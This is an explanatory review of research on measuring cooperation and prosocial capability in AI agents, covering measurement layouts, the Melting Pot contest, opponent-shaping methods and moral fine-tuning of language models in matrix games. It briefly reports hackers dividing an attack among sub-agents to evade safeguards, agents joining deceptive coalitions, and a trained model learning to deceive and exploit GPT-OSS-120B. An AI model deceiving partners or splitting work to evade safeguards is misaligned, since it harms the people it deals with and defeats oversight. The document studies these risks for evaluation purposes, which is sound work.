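Most tasks require several abilities at once, so a low score doesn't show which one is missing. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) introduced a statistical method for this problem, called measurement layouts. The tester first rates how much of each ability each task demands. In the model, success becomes more likely as the agent's ability rises above the demand. The tester then infers the ability levels that would best explain the agent's scores, and uses them to predict its scores on new tasks.

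Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare this to the high jump. If we know an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three. Knowing the athlete succeeded in 85% of past attempts is much less useful, because we don't know how high the bars were.

This made-up example uses two abilities, memory and predicting a partner's next move. Suppose the chance of meeting a demand is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − demand)), which is 50% when the two are equal and 88% when the ability is two levels higher. The agent has to meet every demand to succeed, so the model multiplies the chances. The tester has scores for tasks A and B and wants to predict the score on a new task, C.

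| Task | Memory demand | Prediction demand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | None | 88% (observed) |
| B | 2 | 3 | 44% (observed) |
| C | 5 | 1 | 24% (predicted) |

Task A needs only memory, so a success rate of 88% puts the agent's memory two levels above the demand, at 4. In task B the agent should again meet the memory demand 88% of the time. Its overall success rate is half that, so it must meet the prediction demand 50% of the time, which puts its prediction ability at 3. For task C, the model then gives a success rate of 0.27 × 0.88, or 24%. The agent's average on the first two tasks, 66%, would have been a very poor prediction for task C.

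Task B alone would not have been enough, because an agent with a memory of 2 and a prediction ability of 5 would also succeed at it 44% of the time, but at task C only 5% of the time.

The result also depends on how the statistical model combines the abilities. Suppose strength in one can make up for weakness in the other, so that the model averages the two differences between ability and demand and then converts the average into a probability. The same scores then imply a prediction ability of about 0.5 instead of 3, and a success rate of 32% on task C. A tester would need a couple of hundred attempts at task C to distinguish 32% from 24% reliably. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns about this dependence. An inferred ability is defined by a particular statistical model, so the number is easy to misread when the model isn't stated.

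Burden and colleagues checked their method on 30 simulated agents with known abilities. One team designed the agents, and another, without knowing the design, inferred their profiles from their scores on tests of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly but missed the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to the last place where they had seen the reward. The remedy is to add a task in which the trick fails, and the same remedy applies to a cooperative habit that happens to work in one game.

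Prunty and colleagues ran a similar check with 20 simulated agents and about 19,500 benchmark questions. For their chosen model, the correlation between true and inferred abilities ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across abilities. But they used the same model to generate the scores and to infer the abilities, so the check shows only that the method works if the model is right.

Two language models rated how much each question demanded each of 18 abilities, but disagreed so much about two of the abilities that Prunty and colleagues dropped both. They then merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that demanded one ability often demanded several others. If every task in the illustration had demanded memory and prediction equally, the tester could not have measured those two separately either.

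### Reanalysing the Melting Pot contest

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied measurement layouts to 26 entries in the final of the 2023 Melting Pot contest. The organisers had marked each of the 51 held-out scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 demands. Tešić and colleagues removed three demands whose labels exactly duplicated others, and six that were not associated with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. The remaining seven included reciprocity, forgiveness, teaching and following conventions.

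They fitted a separate model to each entry. Because a demand was either present or absent, each ability is a number between 0 and 1, the chance that the entry can meet that demand. To predict a score, the model multiplies seven numbers, one for each label. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and otherwise a "base chance" that is the same for all absent demands.

For most entries, the measurement layouts predicted scores better than the entry's average did. So did linear regression and two more flexible machine-learning methods, XGBoost and TabPFN, none of which infer abilities. The two flexible methods were slightly more accurate than the layouts, so a tester who only wants predictions has little reason to prefer the layouts. The advantage of the layouts is that they produce a profile people can interpret. For several entries, none of the methods predicted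 well, and Tešić and colleagues analysed profiles only where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores.

This accuracy is weak evidence about new games. Tešić and colleagues averaged the scores over blocks of five episodes, which for most entries gave 16 blocks per scenario and 816 in all. They fitted the model to 653 blocks and tested it on the other 163. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, at least one scenario must have had blocks in both sets. If they split the blocks at random, nearly all the test blocks came from scenarios that were also in the fitting data. Holding back whole scenarios would be a stricter test. Burden and colleagues did something closer to this with entrants to an earlier contest, in which agents searched a simulated arena for a reward. They held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted each agent's success on them. For agents that succeeded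 between 20% and 70% of the time, these predictions were more accurate than using the agent's average success rate.

The main finding of Tešić and colleagues is that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. For example, the entry from Team 1, one of the higher-scoring teams, has an estimated base chance of 0.837 and reciprocity of 0.416. The entry from Team 8 has an estimated base chance of 0.791 and reciprocity of 0.664.

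| Demands in the scenario | Team 1's predicted score | Team 8's predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| None of the seven | 0.837⁷ = 0.29 | 0.791⁷ = 0.19 |
| Reciprocity only | 0.837⁶ × 0.416 = 0.14 | 0.791⁶ × 0.664 = 0.16 |

Team 1's entry is well ahead when the scenario makes none of these demands and slightly behind when it requires reciprocity. An entry that was better at everything would lead in both rows. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation brought no extra benefit. This fits the contest's winner, which used hand-written policies, but Tešić and colleagues found similarly high base chances in several entries that used learning.

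Some of the inferred abilities are hard to interpret. One of the seven labels, "visitor", marks scenarios in visitor mode. Team 1's entry has a visitor ability of 0.974, which is higher than its base chance, so the model predicts a better score when this supposed demand is present. Being in the minority evidently did not make the game harder for this entry, so the high number is poor evidence of a prosocial ability.

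Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sparse and partly redundant. Some demands appear in few scenarios, so the estimates of the corresponding abilities are uncertain. This may be why entries barely differed in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure. The labels for time pressure, choosing partners and ostracism appeared in exactly the same scenarios, so a low score could reflect a weakness in any of the three. The model also did not account for differences between the four game worlds. If a label appears mainly in one world, the inferred ability may partly measure how well the entry plays that world.

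### Why whole games are still needed

A list of properties is useful only if it predicts what happens when agents interact, and a tester can check this only by letting agents interact. Tilli accepts this, and is unsure how much earlier work would still hold if the list omitted or misdescribed an important property. Tilli therefore recommends simulated scenarios for testing whether agents with certain properties produce the predicted outcome, but not as the basis for evaluating agents.

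Supporters of richer worlds can reply that some outcomes depend on the combination of agents. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, bases this point on real cases, including one in which hackers divided an attack among several sub-agents to get past safeguards. Safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to the group. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that an agent that would not deceive anyone on its own may join a coalition that does.

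Tilli's later version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), includes properties that appear only in relation to other agents. A test of these properties must include other agents, which makes it much more like a Melting Pot scenario.

Supporters of solved games can reply that a small game can isolate a single property, such as altruism. Suppose an agent values each point that another player receives at w times a point of its own. In one round of the public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of r, giving a token loses the agent 1 − r/10 points and brings the other nine a total of 0.9r. Giving is therefore correct if w is above (1 − r/10)/(0.9r), which is 0.26 at r = 3 and 0.44 at r = 2. If the agent gives at r = 3 but not at r = 2, its w is between 0.26 and 0.44.

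Two more rounds can test whether the agent understands the game. At r = 12, even a selfish agent should give its tokens. At r = 0.5, giving makes sense only for an agent that values another player's point more than twice as much as its own. An agent that withholds its tokens at r = 12 or gives them at r = 0.5 has probably misunderstood the rules, and its other choices are poor evidence of altruism.

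This still measures altruism only in a game about tokens. To test whether the result applies more widely, the tester could use it to predict which agents will do more of the cleaning in Clean Up, then run them there with unfamiliar partners. If the prediction fails, the agents may value other players' points differently in the new setting, or their cleaning may depend more on another property, such as what they expect their partners to do.

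## Do agents find the strategies known to work?

Two patient players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can each earn 3 points a round by playing tit-for-tat, but agents that learn by trial and error often end up defecting and earn 1. Piche and colleagues credit this finding to Sandholm and Crites, who trained small neural networks on the game in 1996 using naive multi-agent reinforcement learning.

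Each agent in such a pair plays a best response to the other, so the pair fails by missing a better equilibrium.

### Missing the best answer without a conflict of interest

Agents can miss the best strategy even when they always receive the same reward. In the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier proposed in 1998, each player picks one of three actions, and both receive the number in the table for that pair of actions.

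| First player | Second player picks X | Second player picks Y | Second player picks Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Picks B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Picks C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best pair is C with X, but two learners that start by picking at random are unlikely to reach it. Against a random partner, C averages −6.3 points and A averages 3.7, so the first player learns to favour A. The second player favours Z for the same reason. A with Z earns 5 points. The second player can gain a point by switching to Y, and the first can then gain another by switching to B. They stop there, at 7 points, because if either player then switches alone to C or X, both score −30. If the second player mixes X and Y, C is the first player's best choice only when the second plays X more than 77% of the time.

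*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine learning methods on this game, with 25 rounds per game and five training runs per method. Perfect play earns 275 points, or 11 a round. Four of the methods scored exactly 175, or 7 a round, in all five runs, even at their best point in training. The highest average was 195, from a method in which each agent separately estimates what its own actions are worth. Because that average is above 7 a round, at least one of the method's runs must have found the 11-point pair of actions some of the time.

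A second game from the same study suggests that the penalty for a mismatch is the cause. Two combinations of actions earn 10 points, a safe combination earns 2, and mixing up the two good combinations brings a penalty. All nine methods learned to earn 10 points a round when the penalty was zero, but earned only 2 when it was 25 or more. The best play is the same in both cases, but with a partner that acts at random, the safe action earns more on average once the penalty exceeds 8.

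### Taking the partner's learning into account

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) avoided mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma with a method called LOLA. A naive learner estimates how a small change to its policy would affect its score against the partner's current policy. A LOLA learner, as Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, first works out a naive partner's next learning step and how that step depends on the LOLA learner's own policy. It then adjusts its policy to score well against the partner as it will be after that step. Punishing a defection lowers the learner's score now but makes cooperation the higher-scoring choice for the partner to learn, and LOLA takes into account the learner's later gain from that cooperation.

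Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners learned to defect in every situation, while pairs of LOLA learners usually learned tit-for-tat. Nobody had programmed the strategy in, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the result surprised the researchers.

However, a LOLA learner must have access to its partner's parameters or fit a model to the partner's behaviour. It also assumes that the partner is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. The computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, so Piche and colleagues considered it impractical for language models.

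### Three games for language models

Language models might not need such help, since they start with habits learned from human text. Piche and colleagues tested this with three games, each lasting ten rounds:

- The prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt never names the game, and it calls the actions A and B.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, and both players can see all the values. Each player claims a number of each item. If the claims for an item add up to more than ten, the players share it in proportion to their claims.
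- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each secretly holds rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points apiece to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message before making a claim.

The two splitting games are simple enough to work out good and bad outcomes by hand. In Trust-and-Split, giving every coin to the player who values it more produces 100 points a round, an average of 50 per player. If both players claim everything, each gets five coins and the average falls to 27.5 points. The corresponding figures for Split No-Comm are 127.5 and 82.5.

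Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with naive multi-agent reinforcement learning. All of them ended at the greedy level in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above that level and drifted down to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents truthfully told each other which hand they held, but then claimed all the coins.

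### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for small networks. An advantage is the difference between the score that followed a move and the average score at that point. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage for the agent is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

credit for the move in round t = A₁(t) + β × d × A₂(t) × [d × A₁(t−1) + d² × A₁(t−2) + ...]

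A₁ is the agent's advantage, A₂ is its partner's, d is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum in brackets measures how well the agent has been doing recently. Training reinforces moves that help the partner when the agent has done well, and moves that hurt the partner when it has done badly.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +3 for its partner. Take β = 0.5 and d = 0.9, the values Piche and colleagues used for the prisoner's dilemma. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was +2, the new term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43. The credit is then −1 + 2.43 = 1.43, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −1 − 2.43 = −3.43, so cooperation becomes less likely. Without the new term, the credit would be −1 in both cases.

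With the new term, agents in the prisoner's dilemma averaged 2.96 points a round when playing each other. With β set to zero and everything else unchanged, they averaged 1.0. A pair that cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth would average 2.8, so most pairs must have cooperated to the end. A selfish agent that knew the length of the game should instead defect in the last round.

This is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn to reciprocate. It is weaker evidence that such a model could discover reciprocity on its own, because the formula already rewards helping a partner after good rounds and hurting it after bad ones. Training also requires the partner's advantages, which a company training its own agent against a competitor's would not normally have, though the finished agent doesn't need them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent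 Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, with a term for each of the other players.

The method hasn't yet proved easy to reproduce. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) could not repeat its original result with small networks in the prisoner's dilemma in any of six runs, though they matched LOLA's published scores. No code for the original experiment was available, so they had to rebuild it, and the fault may lie in their reconstruction. Piche and colleagues trained a different language model, Olmo3, three times on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and its outputs became malformed each time.

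### Cooperators, defectors and the choice of objective

To see what the agents had learned, Piche and colleagues paired them with cooperators and defectors. In Split No-Comm, these are short programs. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators are models trained on the joint reward and the defectors are models trained on their own reward. Each cell gives the average points per round for the first and second player. "Aligned" means only that an agent was trained with Advantage Alignment.

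| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with aligned | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Aligned with cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Aligned with defector | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator with defector | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |

The best attainable score against a defector in Split No-Comm is 82.5, and the aligned agents nearly reached it. They did much better than the cooperators, who scored 68.3.

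Whether the aligned agents played well with cooperators depends on the objective. The cooperator in Split No-Comm never retaliates, so a selfish player should claim everything and earn 141.7. A player who wants the largest total should claim only what it values more and half of the rest, which earns each player 127.5. The aligned agents averaged 134, which is 7.7 points below the selfish optimum, and the pair's total was 18.3 points below the joint optimum of 255.

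These averages mix two kinds of agent, because two of the eight training runs in each splitting game ended in greedy play. If the two greedy agents in Split No-Comm played exactly like the defector program, the other six averaged about 131 points, compared with 114 for the cooperators. Most runs therefore produced an agent that exploited cooperators only slightly. In the prisoner's dilemma, aligned agents cooperated with an unconditional cooperator. This is correct for the joint total, but it gives up 2 points a round under the selfish objective.

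### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Piche and colleagues also used the harder test described earlier, training a new agent, a Qwen model, against a frozen one. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model learned to deceive GPT-OSS-120B, and its reward rose while GPT-OSS-120B's fell. Another learner began to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 training steps, though this was a single run. Both frozen models used low reasoning effort, so they might resist better when they reason for longer.

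The new agent learned to cooperate with the frozen aligned agents. The aligned agents answered greedy claims with greedy claims and returned to cooperation when their partner did, so cooperating gave the new agent the highest reward.

The success against GPT-OSS-120B is a useful control because it shows that this kind of training can find a weakness when one exists. The aligned agents could still have a weakness that is harder to find. Repeating the search from many starting points, or with a stronger model as the opponent, would make the result more convincing.

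### Cooperation from ordinary learning

More recent work suggests that naive learners can learn to cooperate if they meet a wider range of partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent learned only from its own reward. It played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed partners, whose chances of cooperating after each outcome were picked at random. Nobody told the agent which kind it was facing.

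The learners came to cooperate with each other, both with a standard learning method and with a new one that plans ahead using a learned model of the game. They ended in mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the fixed partners or kept them but identified each one at the start. Telling an agent whom it is facing can make a test fairer, as an earlier section explained, but during training it may prevent the agent from learning to cooperate.

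Weis and colleagues explain the result in stages and tested each one separately:

1. An agent that meets many unknown partners learns to work out how its partner plays and to adapt within the game.
2. This makes the agent open to extortion. A partner can behave so that the agent's best reply is to cooperate more, while the partner takes the larger share of the points.
3. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthens the change.

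To test the second stage, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that quickly found the best response to various fixed partners, then trained a new agent against it. With the standard method, the new agent scored about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point each player would have got from mutual cooperation. So an agent that does very well against fixed partners can still be exploited by one that learns.

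Lee and colleagues went further and trained the learning rule itself. They trained their program, DUOS, against copies of itself, naive learners and simple fixed players to produce a rule for changing an agent's policy after each match. The finished rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has observed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents using the rule cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end.

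The same rule produced a very different result against a naive learner. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and the DUOS agent in only 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with the DUOS agent using its final policy, unchanged, from the first match on. This time the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so the changes in the DUOS agent's policy over time must have led it to cooperate in the original matches. DUOS met its objective, which was to maximise the agent's reward except when it played a copy of itself, but a tester who wanted prosocial behaviour would have to mark the same play as a failure.

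### Starting the agent at the right answer

An agent's final score rarely shows why it failed to learn a good strategy. Piche and colleagues removed parts of their training procedure one at a time. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained without the Advantage Alignment term learned to be greedy and averaged 29.0 points. Agents trained with the term, but without comparing games that had the same random draws, averaged 27.0. They had hardly learned anything, because luck made it too hard to tell good moves from bad ones.

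A tester who knows the right strategy can find the cause more directly. The tester first trains the agent to imitate that strategy, for example from records of a program playing tit-for-tat, and tests the trained agent with a panel of partners. The tester then resumes the original training to see whether the agent keeps the strategy.

- If the agent can't learn to imitate the strategy, it probably lacks the capacity.
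- If it keeps playing the strategy, the original training could hold the right answer but couldn't find it.
- If it abandons the strategy for something worse, the learning rule doesn't hold the right answer, and a better search alone won't help.

If the agent abandons the strategy and scores higher against the same partners, the answer key is probably wrong.

An agent can lack the capacity to play a known strategy for several reasons. If it can't see or remember its partner's last move, it can't play tit-for-tat, however long it trains. Peshkin and colleagues point out that when agents see only part of the situation, the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one with it. They also give an example in which agents are limited because they act separately. One agent chooses a drink and another chooses the food, and the best plan is milk with cereal 90% of the time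 and vodka with pickles the other 10%. If each randomizes independently, they will sometimes serve vodka with cereal. Learning rules can have similar limits. In a coin-collecting game, the DUOS rule could only rescale an ordinary learning step, and it learned much like an ordinary learner.

In the climbing game, the difficulty is finding the answer. Two learners that start at C and X have no reason to switch, since either would lose at least 11 points by switching alone. Even if each sometimes picks at random, C and X remain the best replies to each other until random picks make up more than half of all moves. The methods that settled at 7 points would therefore probably have stayed at 11 if they had started there.

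Tit-for-tat is less secure under naive learning. Suppose two agents start with it in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. While both cooperate, neither has to punish, so their rewards don't reinforce retaliation. When one defects by accident, the other earns 30 points from then on by forgiving it and only 26.3 by retaliating, so training favours forgiveness. But once an agent retaliates against fewer than 74% of defections, its partner earns more by defecting than by always cooperating, and naive learners can return towards mutual defection.

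This calculation gives a prediction for a specific pair of strategies, but the evidence so far is partial. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) describes a test of this kind in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players can respond to each other's choices. Naive learners had ended in mutual defection from other starting points. The test started naive and LOLA learners near a policy that cooperates with about 95% of cooperators and 5% of defectors. Both kinds of learner cooperated a lot at first and became more forgiving than the policy they had started with. The LOLA learners kept taking their opponent's choice into account.

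Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) note in *COLA* that LOLA can move away from a stable solution even after reaching one. Standard learners can do this too. When Weis and colleagues trained pairs of extorting agents with the standard method, the pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection.

The language models that Piche and colleagues trained also started out fairly cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma and then became greedy. They had not started with tit-for-tat, so this doesn't show that naive learning makes agents abandon it. If the models cooperated whatever their partner did, learning to defect was the correct response under their objective. A proper test would be to take the agents that had learned to reciprocate through Advantage Alignment, set β to zero and continue training.

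### What would settle the question

The results conflict less than they seem to. Naive learning failed when language models trained only with each other, and it succeeded when small networks also met random fixed partners. Piche and colleagues varied the partners somewhat by letting agents play older versions of themselves, but without the Advantage Alignment term all the agents still became greedy. Older versions of one agent, however, may resemble each other far more than random partners do.

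The most informative next experiment would therefore be to train three groups of language models, with at least ten training runs per group. The first group would train on their own reward alone and play half their games against random fixed partners whose identity they don't know. The second would train only with each other, and the third would start from tit-for-tat. The tester would then freeze the agents, measure their regret against partners they hadn't met, and train new opponents to exploit them.

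If the first group learned to reciprocate in nearly every run and the second did not, that would show that ordinary training can find these strategies and that the choice of partners explains the earlier failures. If the first group failed but the third kept playing tit-for-tat, the models would need a better way to search. If the third group also drifted into defection, the learning rule would need to change.

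Piche and colleagues trained no model above 8 billion parameters, and a larger, more capable model might work out the value of reciprocity before training begins. *SODE* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that reasoning models, prompted to play without training on the games, often calculated the expected payoff of a single round and defected when this was not the best choice. A model that makes this mistake may know how to play tit-for-tat but be trying to maximize its payoff in one round instead of the whole game. The tester can check by stating the discount factor and asking the model to compare total payoffs over the whole game. If it then cooperates, it didn't need training to discover the strategy.

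## Does the learned behaviour carry over when the game changes?

An agent that has found a good strategy in one game may have learned why the strategy works, or only what to do in that game. To distinguish these possibilities, Tennant and colleagues tested their trained models on four new games. Some models had been trained to maximise their own points, some to follow a norm against defecting on a cooperator, and some to maximise the sum of both players' points.

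The four new games had two players and two actions, like the training game, but the actions had new names. Two were the stag hunt and the coordination game in which both players do best by choosing "defect". The third was chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The fourth was Bach or Stravinsky, where the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

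The model trained on the norm still followed it in the new games. The model trained on the group total cooperated in every game, even the coordination game.

### One habit, two answer keys

The two models had different answer keys, so their results alone don't show that agents should be trained on norms instead of outcomes. An agent that always cooperates never defects on a cooperator, so it obeys the norm in every game. The same agent fails on the group total when a game rewards something other than cooperation. A model that had learned only to cooperate could therefore have produced both results.

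A stricter test of the norm would also count the agent's own points in its reward. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains the agent 1 point whatever its partner does. If the partner has just cooperated, the penalty of 3 for defecting outweighs that gain, so the agent should cooperate. If the partner has just defected, there is no penalty, so the agent should defect. Counting each move by itself, the right policy is to copy the partner's last move, and an agent that always cooperates fails against a partner that always defects.

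The new games also differ in how well they test the group-total model. In the stag hunt, cooperating raises the total from 3 to 8 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the partner defects, so a habit of cooperating always gives the right answer. In the usual form of Bach or Stravinsky, both ways of matching produce the same total, so either action is correct against a partner who picks at random. The coordination game is much more informative because, against a random partner, "defect" produces an average total of 4 points and "cooperate" produces 1.

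### What the group-total model had learned

In the coordination game, "cooperate" is only the researchers' name for the worse of two options, and the model never saw that name, so choosing it doesn't show that this model had become too cooperative. The choice isn't generous either, because it gives a partner who picks "defect" nothing instead of 4 points. The model must have chosen it for some other reason, such as its place in the payoff table or a resemblance between the new names and the old ones. It may also have misread the payoffs.

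The names of the moves had some influence, because the model's play changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the names used in training. An agent that chose moves by their consequences would make the same moves whichever names they had. But the names can't be the whole explanation, because the model also cooperated when the moves had new names.

Some of the cooperation may not come from the training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, cooperated too much in standard economic games before any fine-tuning and responded little to incentives. Such a model will cooperate in a new game whatever it practised. The tester should therefore run the model without fine-tuning through the same games and count only the difference in cooperation as transfer.

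### A correct answer to a one-round problem

As an earlier section explained, whether the selfish models were right to defect against tit-for-tat depends on how much credit training gave a move for rewards in later rounds. Tennant and colleagues describe no such credit, and if there was none, defecting was correct.

The learned behaviour, defecting, is the right answer to a one-round problem, though, which limits where it can carry over. Suppose a tester pairs the same model with the same partner but applies a discount factor of 0.9 to later rounds. Defecting throughout now earns 13 points, while cooperating throughout earns 30. The learned behaviour is now a mistake, even though the payoffs, the partner and the names of the actions haven't changed since training. A list of what changed between training and test should therefore include the weight on future rounds.

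### Unlearning a selfish strategy

Tennant and colleagues rewarded a model for its own points for the first 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for the second half of training. After the switch, the model gave up the selfish strategy it had learned. A developer could use this method to correct a model that has already learned unwanted behaviour.

But both halves used the same game and action names, so the model could have satisfied the new reward by switching from one word to the other, without becoming less selfish in other games. To check, a tester could save the model at episode 500 and again at episode 1,000, and run both copies through games that neither half included. The first copy might give nothing in a public goods game with ten players and a multiplier of 5. If the second copy gives everything, the moral reward has changed the model's behaviour outside the training game.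 If it also gives nothing, the selfish strategy persists outside the game where the developer corrected it.

### Moving further from the training game

The four new games closely resembled the old one. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, argue that this similarity and the large number of training steps make it difficult to prove that the models generalised. The objection seems fair, because the games share a format and the trained behaviour remains acceptable in most of them.

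An and Du tried to do better with written moral dilemmas, each offering two actions. To create the answer key, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the action that fits each dilemma best for each of three ethical frameworks (utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics). An and Du then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by rewarding both its choices and its reasoning. On dilemmas kept out of training, its alignment score rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training and by 0.450 after deontological training.

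The dilemmas vary far more in content than matrix games do, but they also share a format. In the test set, the first action is the deontological answer 74.7% of the time. Unless An and Du shuffled the order, a model that always chose the first action would match the deontological answers at that rate. It would match the utilitarian answers only 58.5% of the time.

The size of the gains also needs careful interpretation, because the alignment score measures how much a model agrees with each framework relative to the others, not the share of dilemmas it gets right. The scores add up to 1, and a setting called the temperature controls how much small differences in agreement affect them. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that agrees with one framework 80% of the time and with each of the others 60% of the time scores 0.79 for the first and 0.11 for each of the rest. At a temperature of 1, no score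 could rise by more than 0.42, so the study must have used a lower temperature. The raw agreement rates would be easier to interpret.

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tests transfer to much less similar settings. It describes a language model fine-tuned with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games with no moral language. In interactive environments unrelated to those games, the model took up to 35% fewer harmful actions. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, not two-player reciprocity games, and only when the complexity of the training environment suited the model's ability.

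If the result holds up, it is the best evidence so far that practice in small games can change behaviour outside them. But the 35% is the largest reduction, so a typical one may be much smaller. An agent can also take fewer harmful actions because it does less of everything, so a tester should check that it still completes its tasks.

One possible reason the public goods game works better is that copying a partner's last move is often good enough in a two-player game. A larger group has no single move to copy, so the agent may have to learn how its own contribution affects everybody else. Researchers could test this explanation in solved games by setting the multiplier below 1. An agent that has learned how contributions affect the group should then stop giving, while one that has only learned to give would carry on.

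### Lessons that lowered payoffs

Behaviour can also carry over when it should not. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four language models play simpler games to prepare for a ten-round public goods game. In the final game, each player received 20 tokens a round, and contributions were multiplied by 1.6. After seeing the contributions, a player could pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

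The full curriculum began with a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, then one for four players, then a three-round public goods game without punishment. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a short strategic lesson from the record of play. Madmoun and Lahlou put these lessons at the start of the players' later prompts. They ran about 30 groups for each of the first four rows of the table.

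| Preparation | Average tokens per player in the final game |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All the earlier games, in random order | 182.0 |
| All the earlier games, in the planned order | 153.6 |
| All the earlier games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered payoffs by 27.4%. Groups given neutral lessons, such as "Consider your options carefully", did better than groups with no preparation, which suggests that the content of the strategic lessons caused the lower payoffs. The players' written reasoning supports this. With the strategic lessons, 62% of the reasoning showed what Madmoun and Lahlou call learned pessimism, the expectation that others will defect because they did so in earlier games. With neutral lessons, the figure was below 5%. One player cited the four-player prisoner's dilemma as its reason for defecting from the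 first round.

Pessimism about cooperation can't explain the whole loss, as a little arithmetic shows. Each token put in the pool adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, and each token spent on punishment removes 4 (1 from the punisher and 3 from the target). A player's average over ten rounds is therefore

200 + 0.6 × (tokens contributed per player) − 4 × (tokens spent on punishment per player).

If nobody contributes and nobody punishes, everyone ends with 200 tokens. The players who went through the full curriculum averaged less than that, 153.6, so they must have spent an average of at least 11.6 tokens each on punishment. One player, whose group had practised only the short public goods game, justified a punishment by citing lessons from earlier stages, although that game had no punishment option.

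Madmoun and Lahlou list a cooperation rate of 0.0% for both the full curriculum and the version with neutral lessons, but the formula shows that this can't mean nobody contributed. To average 251.1 tokens, the players with neutral lessons must have put in at least 85 tokens each, an average of 8.5 of their 20 per round. The rate may count only players who gave everything, or rounds in which the whole group did. Whatever it counts, it is the same for the worst and best groups in the table, so the payoffs are a better guide.

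Whether the pessimistic player made a mistake depends on its partners. Every player was prompted to maximise its own score over exactly ten rounds. If all the players are selfish and reason backwards from the known last round, giving nothing from the start is the equilibrium, just as in the short games. Giving nothing is a mistake if the others are ready to punish it. Withholding all 20 tokens gains a player 12, and the others can cancel that gain by spending 4 tokens between them.

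The comparison is also sensitive to details that should not matter. The earlier games did not change the models themselves, and the neutral lessons gave players no extra information about the final game, yet players with these lessons earned 39 tokens more than players with no preparation. In a separate experiment on messaging, groups that could not send messages averaged 184.4 tokens, compared with 211.7 for the unprepared groups in what appears to be the same game. The harm from the full curriculum is large enough to take seriously, but these differences suggest that its size depends on the wording and the set-up.

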